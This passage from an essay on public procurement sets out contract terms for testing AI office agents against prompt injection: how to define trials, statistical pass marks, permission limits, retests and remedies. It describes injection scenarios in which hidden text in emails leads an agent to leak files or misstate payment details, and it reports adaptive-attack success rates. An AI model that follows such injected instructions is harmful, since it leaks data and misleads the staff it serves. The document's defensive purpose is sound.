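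The list is clearer than the one in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. But section 1512 requires the department to write a policy and does not directly oblige suppliers to do anything. The policy could require officials to test an agent for hidden instructions without requiring its supplier to help.

Section 1513 directs the department to develop a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The framework must cover risks from staff, supply chains, poisoned data, adversarial tampering and theft, and must build on existing frameworks and NIST's security publications. The department must then require contractors to follow the framework by amending its purchasing regulation, the DFARS, or taking similar action.

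"Adversarial tampering" might not cover every prompt injection, because a hostile email doesn't change the model itself. Section 1512 lists prompt injection separately, so the department could make the coverage clear by using the same list in both the policy and the framework.

Congress also asked for a report on the framework by mid-June 2026, but that report does not bind contractors. They have no obligations under section 1513 itself until the department changes the DFARS or writes the requirements into individual contracts.

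The DFARS already had a cybersecurity clause, 252.204-7012, when Congress passed the Act. It requires contractors to protect sensitive defence information on their own systems and to report cyber incidents. A contractor could comply by securing its network and still deliver an AI agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

### When a contract cites a NIST publication

A voluntary NIST publication binds a supplier when the contract incorporates it by reference. The contract must identify the document and state what the supplier must do with it, but does not have to reproduce the text. A contract that lists SP 800-53 only as background reading creates no duty to apply its controls.

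GSA's drafts and final clause cite NIST documents, but these references require little of suppliers. The March draft asked for documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", which a supplier could provide without running any particular attack test. The June draft used version 1.0 of the framework to define the companies in the supply chain, but GSA removed those definitions from the final clause. The final clause cites SP 800-53, Revision 5, to help define an open-source component, and this citation does not require the supplier to apply any security controls.

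The wording also decides what happens when NIST publishes a new edition.

| Wording in the contract | Edition the supplier must follow | Effect of a new edition |
|---|---|---|
| Names a revision, such as "SP 800-53, Revision 5" | That revision | None, unless the parties amend the contract |
| "In effect when the solicitation was issued" | The edition current on that date | None for this contract; the next one may use the new edition |
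| "As amended" or "the current version" | The newest edition | New duties, possibly with no time to prepare |
| Names the publication without a revision | Open to dispute | The parties may disagree about whether it applies |

Under the version of GSA's regulation in Koses's memo, an undated citation of a statute, executive order, OMB circular or certain other government rules includes later amendments unless the text states otherwise. NIST publications are not on that list, so a supplier could argue that a new NIST edition does not automatically change its duties, though the omission alone might not settle the matter.

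The Defense Department's cybersecurity clause required contractors to follow the edition of NIST's SP 800-171 in effect when the department issued the solicitation. In May 2024, NIST was about to publish Revision 3, which would have applied to every new solicitation immediately. The department therefore issued a class deviation that kept contractors on Revision 2.

Naming a fixed edition of a standard tells the supplier what it must build, but can leave the agency with newer requirements that the contract doesn't cover. Under OMB's Circular A-130, agencies are generally expected to bring existing systems into line with new NIST standards and guidelines within a year of publication. Suppose NIST added a control against prompt injection to SP 800-53 during an agency's three-year contract that named the previous revision. The agency might have to apply the new control to its office agent, but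 the supplier would not have to build it for the original price. Under the usual terms for commercial products, both sides must agree to such a change in writing.

Requiring "the current version" avoids that negotiation because the supplier carries the risk of new editions. The supplier may then raise its price to cover work that nobody can yet describe, or dispute how quickly it must comply. An agency can reduce both problems by naming an edition and requiring the supplier to assess each new one within a set period, with a price for any changes the agency orders.

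## What would a clause need for compliance to be checked?

Suppose the only sentence about attacks in the office agent's contract is "The system shall be resilient to adversarial inputs." A month after delivery, hidden text in an invoice email makes the agent send a personnel file to a stranger. The buyer argues that the agent was not resilient. The supplier replies that the agent had ignored hundreds of similar emails and that no language model resists every attack. Neither can prove its case, because the contract does not specify how much resistance the buyer paid for. If the buyer withholds payment, a court may find the buyer in breach.

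A stricter clause would not solve this. If it requires that the system "shall withstand all adversarial inputs", one successful attack proves a breach, but no honest supplier can sign the contract.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. It concludes that a claim of robustness has to identify what the auditor is assessing, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for acceptance. The sentence in the contract covers the conditions only vaguely and has no criterion. A contract also needs terms for what happens when the system does not meet the criterion.

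### The agent, the harm and the attacker

"The system" could mean the language model, the agent built on it, or the agent as the buyer has set it up. Gowling WLG's *Procuring trust* warns public buyers that they can't tell what they are buying from a label such as "AI-powered". A schedule to the contract can list the model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters, so a tester can check that the agent under test is the one in use.

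The clause also needs a list of results the agent must avoid. Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) recommend starting with the worst thing an agent could do, tracing the ways it could happen, and designing the system to rule them out. Their paper, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, is a comment to CAISI from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In their view, most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent a permission it should never have had. For the office agent, the list might include sending a file to an outsider, deleting a file and misstating payment details in a summary.

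The clause could define the attacker as an outsider who can email any employee, knows which model and filters the agent uses, and has practised on a copy. This assumption is demanding but realistic. If the buyer also names its own staff as possible attackers, it should test for jailbreaks separately, because staff can type directly into the agent.

### What counts as one attempt

A supplier that tests its own product can choose weak attacks. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on which ETSI based its standard, recommends independent testers but doesn't require them. A buyer that copies this provision therefore has to change "should" to "must".

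The contract must also define what counts as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cautions that correlated actions do not count as additional independent trials, so sending one email 300 times is not 300 trials. An adaptive attack may take many messages, and *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats the whole attack as one trial with a fixed budget. A clause could define a trial as one attempt by an attacker to reach one goal on one task, with up to 20 revisions.

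The clause also has to name who decides which attacks succeeded, because different judges can score the same responses differently, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) confirms. Mistakes matter most when the contract allows no successes. If a judge wrongly records 0.5% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, an agent that resists all 300 attacks in a test still has a 78% chance of failing. For a leaked file, the buyer's mail log is better evidence than a model's score, and a person should check every success that a program reports.

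### What zero successes in 300 trials proves

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. To find the highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with zero successes in *n* independent trials at the 95% confidence level, set the chance that all of them fail to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *n* × *p* must be about 3, which gives

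*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Zero successes in 300 trials therefore puts the true rate below about 1%. With only 20 trials, the limit is about 15%. (*Limits of Statistical Assurance* gives almost 17% for zero violations in 20 runs, by a slightly stricter calculation.)

This pass mark is hard on suppliers. An agent with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without a successful attack. Passing a test of 1,000 trials that allows up to four successful attacks also indicates a rate below 1%, and the same agent would pass it about 95% of the time. A supplier confident in its product might prefer to pay for the longer test.

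The contract should also specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the true rate. Three successes in 300 trials is a measured rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

All these figures hold only for attacks like those in the test. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, none of 315 first-round attempts against a Claude Opus model succeeded, so the formula would put the success rate for attackers who stop after one message below 1%. By the fifteenth round of the same attacks, 25 of the 315 (7.9%) had succeeded.

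Attackers also choose where to attack, so an average across categories is a poor guide to what happens under attack. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that plan machine maintenance, describes a safety check that intervened on 63% of ordinary queries to one model and 82% of attacked ones, because the attack moved every query into a single category. If a tester divides 300 trials equally among ten goals, zero successes in one goal's 30 trials rules out only success rates above about 10%. A buyer concerned about one particular goal needs 300 trials for that goal.

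The clause also needs to limit the system's permissions and require new red-teaming at regular intervals, because more trials do not cover attacks the tester never tried.

### Limits that a buyer can check directly

A limit on an AI agent's actions can be enforced even if no one recognises an attack. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that reads an email, supposedly from a visa office, asking for the user's passport. Before the agent takes any action, separate software requires a proof that the action meets the agent's obligations. Without having to detect the prompt injection, the software blocked the agent from sending the passport to the address in the email but allowed it to send the passport to the approved consulate.

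*ConfGuard* uses a similar design. An injected instruction can get through only if it requests an action that the operator's rules already endorse, so for that type of attack "there is no attack rate to measure".

Such limits suit a contract well because the supplier controls the software that enforces them and can honestly promise that it works. The buyer can read the agent's permissions, try to send a file from its account, and treat one forbidden message as proof of a breach. But the limits cannot stop an attack that only changes what the agent writes, such as an account number in a summary, so the buyer still needs the statistical test for those attacks.

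### Retests, notice and remedy

Many contracts require a new test only when the supplier replaces the model. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) illustrates the gap with a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after its assessment, the team updates the documents the chatbot searches, and its rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody reassesses it, because the model is unchanged. The paper's system reruns the robustness tests within four hours of such a change. The buyer of the office agent should also be allowed to retest it after a change to its standing instructions, tools, permissions or filters.

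Attacks improve even when the agent stays the same, so the clause should also set a regular date for new red-teaming.

The deadline for reporting incidents should let the buyer meet its own legal duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that suppliers report data breaches within the buyer's regulatory deadline, which is 72 hours under EU data protection law. A supplier that reports within 24 hours leaves the buyer more time to investigate and warn the people affected.

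A remedy must be usable before a dispute reaches court. The buyer needs to be able to suspend the agent, stop paying while it is suspended, demand a repair and a new test by a set date, and end the contract if the agent fails again.

### An illustrative clause for the office agent

The wording below is the author's own illustration. It does not come from any published template, and the numbers are examples.

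1. This clause covers the agent as described in Schedule A, which lists its model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters.
2. "Attacker" means a person outside the buyer's organisation who can email its staff, knows the contents of Schedule A and has practised on a copy of the agent.
3. The agent must not delete a file, or send a file or message outside the organisation, unless a member of staff has approved that exact action. Software that the model cannot override must enforce this limit.
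4. Before accepting the agent, the buyer may have an independent tester play the attacker in 300 trials for each of two goals: (a) a file or message leaves the organisation without approval; (b) a summary misstates the payment details in another sender's email. Each trial may include up to 20 revisions of the attack. The buyer's mail log decides whether the tester has reached goal (a), and a person decides for goal (b).
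5. The agent passes if the tester never reaches goal (a) and reaches goal (b) in no more than 15 trials.
6. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of any change to Schedule A, with access to the new version. The buyer may repeat the test after each change, and every six months with new attacks.
7. The supplier must report every successful or suspected attack within 24 hours of discovering it and provide the agent's logs.
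8. If the agent fails a test or breaks the limit in paragraph 3, the buyer may suspend it and stop paying for it. The supplier must correct the fault and pay for a new test within 30 days. If the agent fails again, the buyer may end the contract and recover the fees paid since the agent last passed.

If the agent emails a personnel file to a stranger, that is a breach under paragraph 3, because the mail log shows a message that nobody approved. If the agent misstates an account number, the supplier has to report it, but the error is not a breach by itself. The tester can use the same attack in the next test.

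The pass mark for goal (a) is zero because ordinary software can block every unapproved message. Goal (b) allows 15 successful attacks in 300 trials because it depends on the model, and adaptive attackers have beaten most leading models far more than 5% of the time. Even that limit may be too strict for some products, so the buyer should ask bidders for test results before setting it. A product that passes could have a true failure rate of almost 8%, so staff should still check account numbers before they pay.

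### Australian and British terms, and a proposal for US agencies

Australia's model clauses are among the more detailed published terms. The government issued version 2.0 in March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. In *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) note that agencies do not have to use the clauses, but the writers expect other customers to copy at least some of the terms. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* builds AI clauses into a complete contract, with terms on acceptance, liability and payment that the EU model clauses leave to the buyer.

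The table compares the template with the UK code, which is voluntary, and with the proposal by Siskind and colleagues for US federal purchases.

| Part of the clause | Australian template | UK code | Siskind and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | A "circuit breaker" that lets the buyer stop the system at once | Only the permissions the system needs | Only the autonomy the task needs, as a purchasing requirement |
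| Tests | The buyer may test; acceptance tests are optional | Security tests before release and deployment | Tests for prompt injection and misuse of tools before authorisation |
| Pass mark for attacks | Left to the buyer | None | None |
| Changes | The buyer approves some model changes; an optional term allows a return to an earlier version | New tests after major updates, as a recommendation | New tests after significant changes to the model or configuration |
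| Incidents | Immediate notice | Support for users, on terms agreed in the contract | Reports to a national centre for sharing information |

The Australian template gives the buyer strong remedies. Under the optional acceptance terms, the buyer can end the contract if the system does not meet the agreed criteria in time. The buyer also does not have to pay for any period when a security incident prevents it from using the product as intended.

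The template's AI section contains no attack test or threshold, which makes other terms harder to apply. A supplier of an off-the-shelf system must stop the system immediately on learning of an "AI Hazard", defined as a circumstance in which its use could plausibly lead to harm. Every supplier of an agent knows that some attacks using hidden instructions will succeed, so a literal reading would require all of them to switch off their products. The parties would probably agree on a narrower reading, but they would have to do so during an incident. A threshold would let them distinguish the ordinary remaining risk from a hazard.

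The term on model changes has a similar gap. The supplier needs approval only for a change that would mean the model no longer meets the agreed requirements. The requirements suggested in the template cover country of origin, ownership and data location. An update that makes the model easier to hijack needs no approval unless the buyer has added a requirement on resistance to attack.

British procurement guidance leaves more to the buyer. In some cases, the UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* tell buyers to use their "commercial judgement" to write suitable provisions on AI. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance*, which summarises those guidelines, lists security testing under contract management. That stage comes after award, when the buyer can insist only on tests the contract already allows.

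The UK code is more useful as a source of wording. It requires developers to tell the organisations that run a system about any AI security threats the developers cannot resolve. The office agent's supplier would have to disclose which kinds of hidden instruction still work on the agent, which would help the buyer decide what permissions to give it.

Siskind and colleagues would go furthest in making such terms compulsory. They want NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for what an agent may do, how it calls its tools, how suppliers control changes to it and how to contain it when it fails. Federal purchasing rules would require compliance, so an agency with no AI specialists would get these protections without negotiating them. The proposal is strongest on permissions, where the same rule can apply to many products. It has no pass mark for resisting attacks that falsify what an agent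 writes, so each agency would still have to set its own.

### Objections to measurable terms

Suppliers can reasonably refuse to promise that an agent will resist every attack, including unknown ones. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expects them to oppose promises about agents' performance because unwanted actions are so hard to predict. The illustrative clause requires only a result in a defined test, limits enforced by ordinary software, and prompt reports and repairs, so a new attack that falsifies one summary does not put the supplier in breach. If suppliers still refuse, regulators can require the buyers they supervise to obtain such terms. The same paper notes that rules of this kind led outsourcing companies to offer special terms to financial firms.

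Cost is a more serious objection. If each of the 600 trials in the clause takes a skilled tester half an hour, one round takes 300 hours, or almost two months of full-time work. A small firm could not pay for that after every update. Several buyers of the same version could share the results, as long as their agents have similar tools and permissions. Siskind and colleagues want CAISI to set up a national testing service for agencies that cannot do the work themselves. Automation also helps. Paul and Nandy report that their system reduced audit labour by about 75% in two case studies, but automated testing misses some attacks that people find. For a small contract, it makes sense to rely mainly on strict permissions, which a competent administrator can check in an afternoon, and to save human red-teaming for agents that can do serious damage.

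Thresholds also go out of date. A limit of 5% may look lax in two years, and a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to pass as suppliers train against it. The parties can put the number in a schedule, review it every year and use new attacks in each test. Paul and Nandy base the threshold on the provider's documented baseline, with a minimum tied to the state of the art, and record the reasons for it. A threshold that tightens automatically could leave the supplier with costs it did not price in, so the contract should specify who pays when the number changes.

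The buyer of a hosted model may have no right to test it by attacking it. The supplier often reaches the model through the online service of another company, which has not signed the contract and may forbid such tests. The supplier should therefore get the model maker's written consent before signing the contract. Practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues also raised the issue of dependence on outside components, and the researchers added it to their list of audit requirements.

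If the model's maker refuses consent to testing, the buyer can ask for existing test results for the same version. It can also ask for a service that keeps that version available while it evaluates the next one, as the UK code recommends. The buyer can enforce some limits itself, for example by setting its own mail server to hold every outgoing message from the agent until someone approves it. A buyer that can get neither consent nor test results should not give the agent any permission whose misuse it could not tolerate.
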